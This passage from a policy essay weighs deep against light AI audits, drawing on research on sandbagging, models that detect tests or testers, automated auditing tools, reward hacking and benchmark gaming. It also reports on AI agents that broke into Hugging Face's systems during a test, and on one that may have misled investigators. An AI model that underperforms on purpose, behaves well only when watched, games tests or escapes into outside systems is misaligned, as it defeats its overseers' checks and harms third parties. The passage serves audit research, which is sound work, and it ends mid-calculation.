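A clean result is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw like those in *AuditBench*. If the auditor runs a search that catches such flaws 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, and it finds nothing, that chance falls to about 4.5% [0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9)]. If the auditor searched by chat alone, which succeeds 35.5% of the time, the chance would fall to 6.7%. The deeper search gives more assurance, but neither result would justify telling the public that the model has no such flaw.

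### Testing for ability and testing for intention

Some of these failures reflect a limit that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, described in 2023. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* he distinguishes capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it would try. He argues that behavioural tests can, under certain conditions, establish what a model is able to do, but cannot establish that its intentions are good.

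The difference comes from what training can correct. If a model pretends to be bad at a task, a tester can train it on that task, and the training will push it towards its best performance. But a model that pretends to mean well already gives the answers that training rewards, so there is nothing for the training to correct. Hubinger sorts tests by how a model could defeat them:

| What the tester does | How a model could defeat the test | What the result can establish |
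|---|---|---|
| Sets tasks and records the answers | By giving the answers that the tester hopes for | Ability or intention, but only if the model isn't gaming the test |
| Rewards the model for succeeding at the task, then tests it | By never trying the action that would earn the reward | Ability |
| Trains the model on solved examples of the same kind as the test, then tests it | By controlling how the training changes it | Ability |
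| Studies why the model behaves as it does | Unknown | Perhaps intention, if anyone learns how to do it reliably |

He considers training on solved examples trustworthy for a long time, because a model would need to predict in detail how training will change its own workings in order to resist it. Taylor and colleagues' results fit this view. Brief training on the test task restored full performance in every model that had been underperforming, after prompting had failed to do so reliably. Training also sometimes improved models that had not been underperforming, so it was better at revealing what a model could do than at identifying which models had been underperforming. Taylor and colleagues caution that real underperformance may be harder to train away than the kind planted for the study.

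Behavioural tests can reveal bad intentions, as when Anthropic's auditor caught three saboteurs from their behaviour alone. But good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good intentions if the model might be pretending, so more hours of the same testing won't settle the question. The auditor would have to look inside the model, and Hubinger conceded that nobody yet knew how to measure whether people understand a model well enough.

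In 2023 he thought there was still time, because most models could not cause a catastrophe even if they tried. That view is harder to defend now that METR has found, in 2026, that AI agents inside four leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment.

### Models that recognise a test, or a tester

Hubinger's worry depends on models being able to tell when someone is testing them. He expected that they would, because a cautious model can assume that everything is a test until it sees proof that testers could not fake, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise. Current models don't need such proof. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by Apollo Research and the MATS training programme that used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found that leading models were surprisingly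 good at telling tests from real conversations.

The effect of test awareness on behaviour varies by model. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, found the internal activity associated with test awareness and turned it up or down. According to a LessWrong post on the study, turning it up in a model called QwQ raised its compliance with requests in one category from 36.2% to 56.3%. In another model, Qwen3, turning it down increased compliance with harmful requests. Tests could therefore overstate the danger from QwQ and understate the danger from Qwen3.

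In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. This difference is a correlation, and the two sets of episodes may have differed in other ways, but the researchers found no systematic influence of such mentions on outcomes. In one episode, the model wrote that it was probably in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct response, then did what the operator had asked.

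Researchers also disagree about what they are measuring. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) adds that models think in different ways about being tested, with different effects on their behaviour. An auditor who suppresses "awareness" in general and repeats the tests may therefore still not observe the behaviour that customers see.

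A model may also behave differently depending on who is testing it. In *User awareness in frontier models* (Transluce, August 2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the names, email addresses and jobs of 280 users. A quarter were well-known people in AI, and a quarter were invented people with the same employers. The rest were celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. Claude then did four tasks unrelated to the user: predicting its own behaviour in dilemmas, estimating its chance of solving hard questions, grading answers, and responding to requests that might be harmful.

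The average effects were small. Compared with ordinary users, well-known people in AI made Claude 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the hard questions. Its grades fell by 0.11 on a ten-point scale. It refused outright about as often with both groups.

Some users produced much larger shifts, especially safety researchers, who made up only 23 of the 280 users but accounted for the five largest shifts and eight of the ten largest. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour dropped by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the results for ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. When Zhong and colleagues tested her name on 24 models from six families, 22 became less confident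 in their own behaviour, 16 of them by a statistically significant amount.

Someone reading the models' reasoning would seldom have noticed this. Claude mentioned a possible test in 1.5% of trials and the user's identity in 0.84%. Older models mentioned such things far more often. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of cases, compared with less than 3% for the latest Claude and GPT models.

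None of these shifts is dangerous, and Zhong and colleagues do not claim they are. But the names with the largest effect belong to the kind of people who carry out safety audits. Auditors can deal with part of the problem with little effort by testing under many ordinary identities. A better remedy is to compare the test results with records of the model's behavior in real use, which auditors can see only if the company grants them deep access. Test awareness therefore supports deeper audits fairly well, but it gives little reason to run longer versions of the same tests.

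### A break-even sum

Even if a deeper audit finds more, it may not find enough to justify its cost. On Brundage and colleagues' estimates, an AAL-2 audit costs at least $400,000–700,000 more than an AAL-1 audit. Take the smallest financial loss that California and Illinois count as catastrophic, $1 billion. The extra spending pays for itself if

reduction in the chance of the loss × $1 billion > $400,000–700,000,

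so the audit has to lower the chance by at least 0.04–0.07 percentage points. That is 4 to 7 chances in 10,000, which seems a low bar.

How low it is depends on numbers nobody has. The reduction is the product of three things: the chance that the company has a flaw that will cause the loss, the chance that the deeper audit finds it when the lighter one would not, and the chance that the company then fixes it in time. If these are 1%, 20% and 50%, the reduction is 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $1 million, and the audit pays. If the chance of such a flaw is only 0.1%, the benefit falls to $100,000 and the audit doesn't pay, but if the loss is then raised to $100 billion, it pays many times over. Only people who already expect a catastrophe will find this calculation convincing.

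The sum also leaves out the cost of delay. Suppose the deeper audit delays a product by a week, and the product would have brought its users and its maker $10 million of benefit in that time. The total cost is then $10.4–10.7 million, and to be worthwhile the audit has to reduce the chance of the loss by more than one percentage point. An audit that runs alongside development would avoid most of this cost.

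The harm from false reassurance is harder to estimate. If a clean report leads managers to relax their precautions, or a regulator to stop asking questions, the audit can increase the risk it was meant to reduce. The danger probably grows with the auditor's prestige, because readers will trust a long and expensive audit more. In Taylor and colleagues' game, 240 person-hours of skilled work still produced mostly wrong answers.

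An audit that breaks even is not necessarily the best use of the money, because a developer might reduce its risk further by spending the same $700,000 on protecting its model weights. The developer or a donor would also pay for the audit, while most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on other people, so an audit can be worth its price to society without seeming worthwhile to the company that has to commission it.

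On reasonable guesses, then, AAL-2 is worth its cost for the developers whose systems could do the most damage. Going deeper is worthwhile only if each further step prevents enough expected loss to cover its own cost. If AAL-3 cost an extra $5 million a year, it would have to lower the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss by half a percentage point, which is possible only if the chance was at least that high to begin with.

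## The argument for light and flexible assessment

People who favour lighter checks doubt that deeper audits are usually worth the added expense and delay. They argue that AI auditing is too immature for detailed rules about its methods, and that AI systems change before a long audit can finish. They also point to the shortage of qualified auditors, and they deny that auditors understand more when they receive more documents.

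Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank that generally favours free markets, has long made the general case for light, flexible regulation. His *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023) describes two defaults for policy. Under the precautionary principle, a new algorithm is "guilty until proven innocent", so its developer must show that it is safe. Under "permissionless innovation", developers are mostly free to build what they like until someone shows that it does harm. His *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that policy should aim to reduce algorithmic risk because eliminating it would be unrealistic, and that one-size-fits-all regulatory mandates "are unlikely to be workable or effective". Thierer (2024) offered Congress the early internet as a model because US policymakers had let new technologies be "born free"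 and had dealt with problems through "flexible regulatory responses".

Thierer objects to governments prescribing one method for everyone, not to auditing itself. He counts algorithmic audits and impact assessments among the ways organisations are already making AI ethics more professional. In *Comments of the R Street Institute*, he pointed a federal agency to the same efforts when it asked for views on AI accountability. He wrote this before any US state required audits of frontier developers, so he was arguing against mandates in general.

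The "innocent until proven guilty" default works well when harm is reversible and outsiders can find the evidence, but neither is reliably true of frontier AI. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* objects to leaving AI companies "grading their own homework" and calls for an independent crash test of the most powerful models. A light audit is a possible compromise because it gives outsiders some way to discover dangers without making developers prove there are none.

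### Rules written before the methods are ready

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma". Because AI changes so quickly, an early rule may entrench an ineffective policy, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm. Most of the group work at universities and non-profits, though one writer has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has since joined OpenAI.

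A law could entrench a bad method, because experienced assessors still disagree about basic questions. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must find a way to sample a model without the model detecting them. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that sampling random conversations does not help anyone anticipate new problems. A law that required only one of these methods would lose the benefit of the other.

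A rule can also become obsolete. Suppose a legislature had required auditors in 2025 to search a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised the person testing it. That would have been sensible at the time, but newer models rarely mention the user's identity. The auditors would still have to do a search that finds little, and a company could cite the empty result as evidence of safety.

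Singer and colleagues support California's approach in SB 53 rather than having governments wait. The law lets developers design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen the field of evaluation and assessment, so that later rules have more to build on. The weakness of this approach is that developers produce much of the evidence, so if they disclose selectively, lawmakers will learn from a biased sample.

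Immature testing methods are a good reason to let auditors choose their methods, but they don't justify keeping audits small. An auditor with unreliable tools may need more time and access than one with good tools, because they can't tell in advance which test will matter. Regulators can also settle many questions before the science of testing matures, such as which systems an auditor may examine, which employees the auditor may interview and who may edit the report. Rules on these questions would still apply if testing methods changed.

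Flexibility makes audits harder to compare, because auditors may use different methods. It also lets a lazy auditor present a weak investigation as professional judgement. Auditors should therefore publish what they did and what they left out.

### How quickly an audit goes out of date

Light audits have a clear advantage in speed, and a simple model shows how large it could be. Suppose a system changes materially every two months on average, and that the changes come at random. The chance that an audit still describes the system t months later is e^(−t/2). If auditors return every T months, the share of the time for which the latest audit describes the current system is

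(2/T) × (1 − e^(−T/2)).

The result is about 17% for a yearly audit (T = 12) and 79% for a monthly check (T = 1).

This calculation overstates the yearly audit's share because it assumes that the auditor reports immediately. If the auditor examines the system on the first day and publishes four months later, the share falls from 17% to about 2%. A monthly check that takes a week to report falls only from 79% to 70%. An auditor on a long assignment could keep updating the findings, but the work would then start to resemble a series of shorter checks.

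An up-to-date report is little use if the auditor missed the flaw. Suppose the yearly audit reports at once and finds 60% of the serious flaws in the system it examines. At a random moment, there is a 17% chance that the latest audit examined the current system, so the chance that it has found a given serious flaw in that system is 17% × 60%, or about 10%. For a monthly check, that chance is about 24% if the check finds 30% of serious flaws, but only about 8% if it finds 10%. The two are equally likely to have found the flaw when the monthly check finds about a fifth as many flaws as the yearly audit, or 13% in this example.

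Real audits can fall on either side of that line, depending on what auditors are looking for. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments with planted flaws, plain chat succeeded more than half as often as the best tool. At that ratio, the monthly check is clearly better. But a monthly visitor who tests only the public product has almost no chance of finding a flaw in a system that managers hide, and more frequent visits won't help.

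The model also assumes that each material change makes the auditor's knowledge out of date, but some flaws last through several changes. For example, a company may have no rules for the internal use of its models through six new versions. If twelve monthly checks each had an independent 10% chance of finding this flaw, they would find it within a year 72% of the time [1 − 0.9^12], compared with 60% for the yearly audit. However, the checks are not independent if the auditor runs the same test every time, because a test that misses a flaw in January will probably miss it in December too. The auditor therefore has to vary the checks to gain much from repeating them.

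The two-month figure is an assumption. By Gomez and colleagues' figures, major releases are more than two months apart, but smaller changes can come on any day. Management practices probably change more slowly, so a yearly audit of them may stay useful for most of the year. The speed argument is therefore stronger for tests of models than for reviews of governance.

### Scarce auditors and short inspections

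Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team, because a role with no counterpart goes unaudited. If he is right, a deep audit of one frontier developer requires specialists in training, security, infrastructure and several other fields, and the developers want to hire the same people. With a fixed supply of auditors, a regulator who insists on one very deep audit may have to leave other companies unexamined.

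A legal duty to commission audits would give people a reason to train as auditors, which might ease the shortage over several years. In the meantime, demand could grow faster than the supply of competent auditors, and companies would hire whoever was available. For the largest developers, the audit prices estimated earlier are less of an obstacle than the time audits take from their senior staff and the risk of delaying a release.

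Some of the best evidence that limited visits can do good comes from outside AI. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's safety inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible for a random inspection but did not get one. The random choice matters because inspectors often visit a workplace after something has gone wrong there. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can give highly inaccurate results.

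Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the comparison group. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales, employment or wages, or made firms more likely to close. This evidence is better than any that exists for AI audits of any depth, and it counts against the view that an outside check is useless unless the inspector sees everything.

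It is unclear how far this result applies to AI. *The evidence is in* quotes Brad Hammock, a lawyer who represents employers, who was not surprised by the result because reducing injuries is the purpose of enforcement. His point about enforcement matters here because workplace inspectors apply established safety rules and can penalise firms that break them, while an AI auditor often has neither an agreed standard nor the power to impose a fine.

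The harms also differ. Workplace injuries are common enough to count, and many have familiar causes. An inspector may prevent some by noticing a missing guard on a machine, whereas an AI auditor may be looking for a danger that has never caused an accident. Besides, Levine and colleagues compared inspection with no inspection, so their study can't show whether a short visit works as well as a long one.

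### A million documents

Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor nothing and giving them "access to a million documents has exactly the same effect", because either way they can't get anything done. This is an exaggeration, but the problem is familiar in other industries. A company can overwhelm an auditor with documents while hiding nothing, and its staff can produce those documents without thinking much about safety.

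A notorious example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had already prepared a safety case that should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The people involved assumed that an aircraft with some thirty years of service must be safe, and they missed long-standing design flaws.

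The same could easily happen with an AI safety case. A team that has already decided to release a model may treat the document as a formality. An auditor who checks only that every heading has text under it will approve the result, and both will look more diligent if the document is longer.

But the Nimrod case is a poor argument for a lighter audit. A reviewer with less time would have read the same documents faster, and would probably have shared the assumption that the aircraft was safe. Finding the flaws required examining the aircraft itself and questioning the people who maintained it. Chiodo proposes a similar remedy, saying that "these auditors need access to people, primarily." Long interviews with engineers and managers are a form of deep access, and companies often resist them more than they resist sending files. The premise that more documents don't bring more insight is therefore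 sound, but it bears more on where auditors should spend their time than on how much time they need.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in lasted six days but had unusually deep access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI gave them about 1,300 unredacted transcripts of its AI agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the agents' messages to each other. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the material.

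OpenAI and the investigators agreed on a narrow scope of seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents' reasoning was and whether they tried to hide their actions. The investigators did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and remedies were adequate. They could therefore explain much of what happened without judging whether the company was safe.

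The unplanned return visits gave the investigators many more transcripts to examine. For the first two visits, they had only about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which were also in the first set. To check how much was still missing, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the transcript each one came from. They estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, its findings would have depended on the much smaller set that OpenAI first selected.

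The investigators also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted, and they could not themselves retrieve data from the company's systems. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it let them publish at most thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

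The volume of evidence was a problem even with AI help. The AI agents that read the transcripts for METR produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators found hard to check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. These analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the break-in, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. Still, they judged that people alone could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

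Some readers thought OpenAI's terms were too restrictive. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted "NTSB-level access", a reference to the US agency that investigates transport accidents. METR has also asked for more in future inquiries. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

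The inquiry is good evidence that a few skilled people can learn a lot in six days if the company cooperates and the questions are specific. It also started from a known incident with a date and a trail of messages. An auditor looking for a danger that has not yet caused an incident has no such starting point and will usually need longer.

### Audits run by software

If auditors are scarce and systems change every few weeks, an obvious response is to automate part of the audit. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a free tool for this. A researcher briefly describes a situation, such as a hospital's AI assistant finding a suspicious memo. One AI model, the auditor, talks to the model under test as its user and simulates the files and software in the scene. It can rewind the conversation and try a different approach if the first reveals nothing. A second model, the judge, then scores the transcripts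 for behaviours such as deception, so the researcher can read the worst ones first.

Petri saves a lot of work. Anthropic's researchers used it to recreate, in about 15 minutes, a test that had once taken them more than an afternoon to build from scratch. They ran the 111 scenarios in its first release on 14 models. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to a non-profit, Meridian Labs, to keep it independent of any AI company. The UK's AI Security Institute uses Petri as a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

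Anthropic itself describes Petri as no substitute for careful human review. One reason is that its scenes are often unconvincing. The auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users did. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter for implausible behaviour and rewrote the scenarios. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models showed awareness of a test. But the more realistic scenes hid the opportunities for misbehaviour so well that some models missed them. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead starts each audit from a real coding session, so the auditor has less to invent.

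Simulation may also miss a great deal of harmful behaviour. *ANCHOR* (2026) compared Petri with an audit of agents working in a live environment, and one model scored 82.1 for harmful behaviour in the live audit but 13.0 in Petri.

Petri's results also depend heavily on how the researcher sets it up. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested it on AI coding agents. One behaviour they looked for was reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task. They kept the models the same and changed only the auditor's background material. When they gave the auditor an existing codebase to make the scene more realistic, the average reward-hacking score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 out of 10 in one pairing of auditor and model, and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. When they gave it records of the model's past performance on a related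 test, the score rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

The records mattered less than this suggests, because a summary of the related test alone had most of the same effect. The background material also had no consistent effect on the other two behaviours in the study. Even so, a developer who wanted a reassuring number could get one by changing the auditor's briefing, without making the model safer.

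*SimpleAudit*, which the Norwegian research organisation Simula developed with Norway's Directorate of Health, is lighter still. Simula estimates that a run of eight scenarios costs about $1–2 with OpenAI's models. Petri is built for exploration, whereas SimpleAudit keeps the scenarios, scoring rules and judge fixed so that users can compare models and repeat the comparison later.

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested whether SimpleAudit's scores are meaningful. They compared models of three sizes with versions whose ability to refuse harmful requests had been removed. With reasonably capable auditors and judges, the scores separated the two versions well, at 0.89 to 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A safe model's score on a single run typically differed from its ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100, but averaging nine runs brought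 the gap below one point. Petri passed the same checks but used about 1.7 times as much computing as SimpleAudit.

The choice of auditor and judge still made a large difference. The smallest judge gave a pass or a low severity rating to 44% of the cases that the strongest judge rated severe. An auditor can even be so strong that it makes every model fail, which hides the differences between them. Gautam and colleagues also used only eight scenarios in these checks, and models much smaller than those of frontier developers.

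Gautam and colleagues then compared two families of models that a Norwegian public agency might use, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 scenarios. The largest Borealis model failed critically in 15.3% of cases, against 22.8% for the Gemma model of the same size, though Borealis did worse on language scenarios. That Borealis model scored 43.7 out of 100 overall. A light audit can identify the better of two models even when neither is good enough. Gautam and colleagues warn against using SimpleAudit's scores to certify safety or to claim that the audit covers every hazard.

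Automated tools are well suited to frequent screening because a developer or auditor can run them after every change and investigate anything odd. They can't detect an undisclosed model or a manager who ignores bad results, so a good score is weak evidence that neither problem exists.

### When the test does the damage

Deep and realistic tests can also cause the harm they are meant to detect. To find out whether an AI agent can break into computers, testers have to give it tools and a target, and they often remove its filters. In 2026, mistakes in setting up such tests let agents reach the systems of outside organisations.

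The break-in at Hugging Face began during a test of this kind. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI had turned off its filters against cyberattacks for the test, and that many of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. After the incident, METR began checking its own evaluations, and by the end of August it had found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties in any of them.

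This risk favours light methods to some extent. A Petri audit simulates the target's tools, so if the model deletes a company's files, no real files are lost. But the gap between Petri and the live audit in *ANCHOR* suggests that some behaviour appears only when the tools are real. If auditors give up realistic tests altogether, the public may be the ones to discover that behaviour after release.

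A hurried test is also more likely to have a mistake in its setup. Before a realistic test of hacking skill, someone should confirm that the agents can't reach the internet, that the tasks are possible, and that a person who can stop the run is watching. These precautions take time and money, which is a reason to run fewer realistic tests and prepare more for each one. They also protect people whose systems an escaped agent might attack, and who never agreed to take part in the test.

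## How fixed tests come to be passed by systems that are not safe

Fixed tests such as SimpleAudit are easy to repeat, and their results are easy to compare. But developers can study them. Once a product launch depends on the score, engineers will work on whatever raises it, and some of that work won't make the system safer.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The simpler version people usually give now is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

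An AI safety test might stop predicting harm once developers train models to pass it. For example, researchers test fifty models whose developers have never seen the test. The models that refuse more of its harmful requests also cause less harm in use, so a regulator makes a high refusal score a condition of release. Developers now want to raise the score, and teaching a model to refuse requests worded like those in the test is much easier than teaching it to recognise a dangerous request in any form. Models trained the easier way score well, and the regulator assumes they are safe, relying on a correlation that researchers found in models nobody had trained for the test.

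Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure and a goal can come apart. The simplest is regressional. A score reflects luck as well as quality, so anyone who picks the top scorer also picks luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If a model's score is its safety plus random noise, and both follow a bell curve and vary independently, the best estimate of how far its safety is above average is

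lead in score × variance of safety / (variance of safety + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, half of the lead is luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

The extremal variant of Goodhart's law occurs when scores move outside the range in which anyone checked the measure. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. Similarly, researchers may show that a safety test works on weak models, and auditors may then use it on models clever enough to work out what the test is for.

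In the causal variant, someone raises the score by changing something that does not cause the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen in AI training. Longer answers may tend to be better because they contain more information. If an automatic grader learns to reward length, training a model against it produces longer answers that are no better.

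In the adversarial variant, a second party has its own goals. British officials in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. A developer that wants to launch a product has a similar reason to look for the easiest way to pass the test.

Optimizing for a flawed measure may only waste effort, or it may do harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that this depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount. Raising the score eventually stops helping if very large gaps are rare enough, but can make the true outcome worse if they are more common. Nobody knows which case applies to most AI safety tests, so regulators can't assume that relying too heavily on a score will at worst waste effort.

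An unsafe system can pass a fixed test because the test defines safety too narrowly, because the developer trained on the test or chose models by their scores on it, or because the system behaves well only while someone is testing it.

### Tests that measure too little

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether HELM Safety, a public set of tests that sums up a model's safety in a single number, measures what it is meant to measure. Four of its five datasets seem to measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. On three of them, nearly every model passed nearly every question, with average pass rates of 92–94%, so the scores hardly distinguish one model from another. The scores alone also can't show whether the models have become good at refusing or their developers trained them on similar questions.

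The fourth dataset, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%, which left enough variation to study. Stewart and colleagues reasoned that if HarmBench measures one tendency to refuse, one number per model should predict which questions the model passes. They hid a fifth of the answers that 81 models gave to 398 questions and tried to predict them from the rest. The best method with one number per model had a prediction error of 0.322, while a method with three numbers had an error of 0.258. The three numbers stood for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. A HarmBench score therefore blends several tendencies, at least for this group of models.

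Combining these categories into one score could mislead an auditor concerned with catastrophes. HarmBench has 100 questions about copyright and 56 about chemical or biological harm. A model that helped with all 56 chemical and biological requests but refused everything else would score 86%, the same as a model that reproduced 56 copyrighted texts and refused everything else.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only for known risks with predetermined triggers. Just two look for dangers that nobody has foreseen. The review also found that 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass-fail rates, and only 36 distinguish between levels of severity.

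Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse a kind of request by how often users make it. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 80.6% of those about violence and extremism. In a collection of real conversations, such requests made up 0.05% and 0.79% of the total. That works out to about one unrefused self-harm request in 91,000 conversations and one about violence in 650. (The paper's figure for violence is higher, but it doesn't follow from the paper's own inputs.) The model looks only moderately worse on violence in the test, but unrefused requests about violence are about 140 times more common in use. For catastrophic risks, this method could mislead an auditor who doesn't also weigh severity, because very few users ask for help with a pathogen.

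A test can also examine the wrong kind of system. Many safety tests are questionnaires that describe a situation and ask a chatbot what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are unlikely to predict how an AI agent would act. In their example, a model is told that its company will replace it tomorrow and asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent working at that company would instead find an email about the replacement among messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy and some files. Nobody would tell the agent that the email was important or give it two answers to choose from. They concede that the evidence is still preliminary, but a developer who wants to claim that an agent is safe should have to test the agent.

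Weak measurement is a problem in AI testing generally. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) both summarise a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half of the benchmarks either had a contested definition of what they measured or had none, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

*Safetywashing* (2024) reported that scores on around half of AI safety benchmarks closely tracked a model's general ability and the amount of computing used to train it. A company could therefore claim progress on safety simply by building a more capable model. But more capable models tended to do worse on tests of flattery and of whether a model could help make weapons.

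### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit every year and publish a summary. The required audit measures fairness only by impact ratios for sex and race, so it leaves out age and disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, not even the usual warning line of 0.8.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The missing reports don't prove that anyone broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool plays a large enough part in the decision. Employers judge this for themselves, so two companies with the same software can reach opposite conclusions.

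Of the 386 ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8. This could be because the tools were fair or because employers withheld worse results. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search. Employers had a reason to withhold low ratios, which can attract discrimination lawsuits, and the city rarely checked who had published.

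Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it appears to, because each audit contains many ratios and the sample was larger and more recent. The bigger problem was that in 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants.

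Missing demographic data can change an impact ratio substantially. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be women, for an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected every one, the true rate for women would be 30% (45 of 150), and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to about 1.27. Under similarly extreme assumptions, which they consider unlikely, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others.

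Some auditors did not use real applicants. The law permits test data when an employer has too little data of its own, and one audit gave imaginary applicants randomly generated scores. The formula divides by the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did.

The city did not catch many of the errors either. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. City officials had found one problem in 32 posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

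Even though the law's formula is fixed, the employer can still influence which software gets an audit, which data the auditor uses and whether applicants see the result. The law has no pass mark, so it can't show whether hiring software overfits to a test.

### Training on the test, or choosing by it

Benchmark contamination happens when a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data. This can happen by accident, because developers take much of that data from the internet, where researchers publish and discuss tests. A model trained on this data may memorise the right response to each question without learning to behave safely in general.

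*Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of the people who build safety benchmarks, cites earlier research in stating that leaked questions and uniformly high scores make many public benchmarks invalid. Yu and colleagues also warn that models may already have been exposed to questions that test designers meant to hold back. Neither source counts the safety tests that contamination has spoiled, so the size of this well-established risk remains uncertain.

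A developer can also overfit to a test without putting any of it into training. Suppose a company has twenty versions of a model, each of which behaves unsafely 5% of the time. The test has 100 questions and allows one failure. The chance that a given version passes is

0.95^100 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 ≈ 3.7%.

If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the twenty passes is

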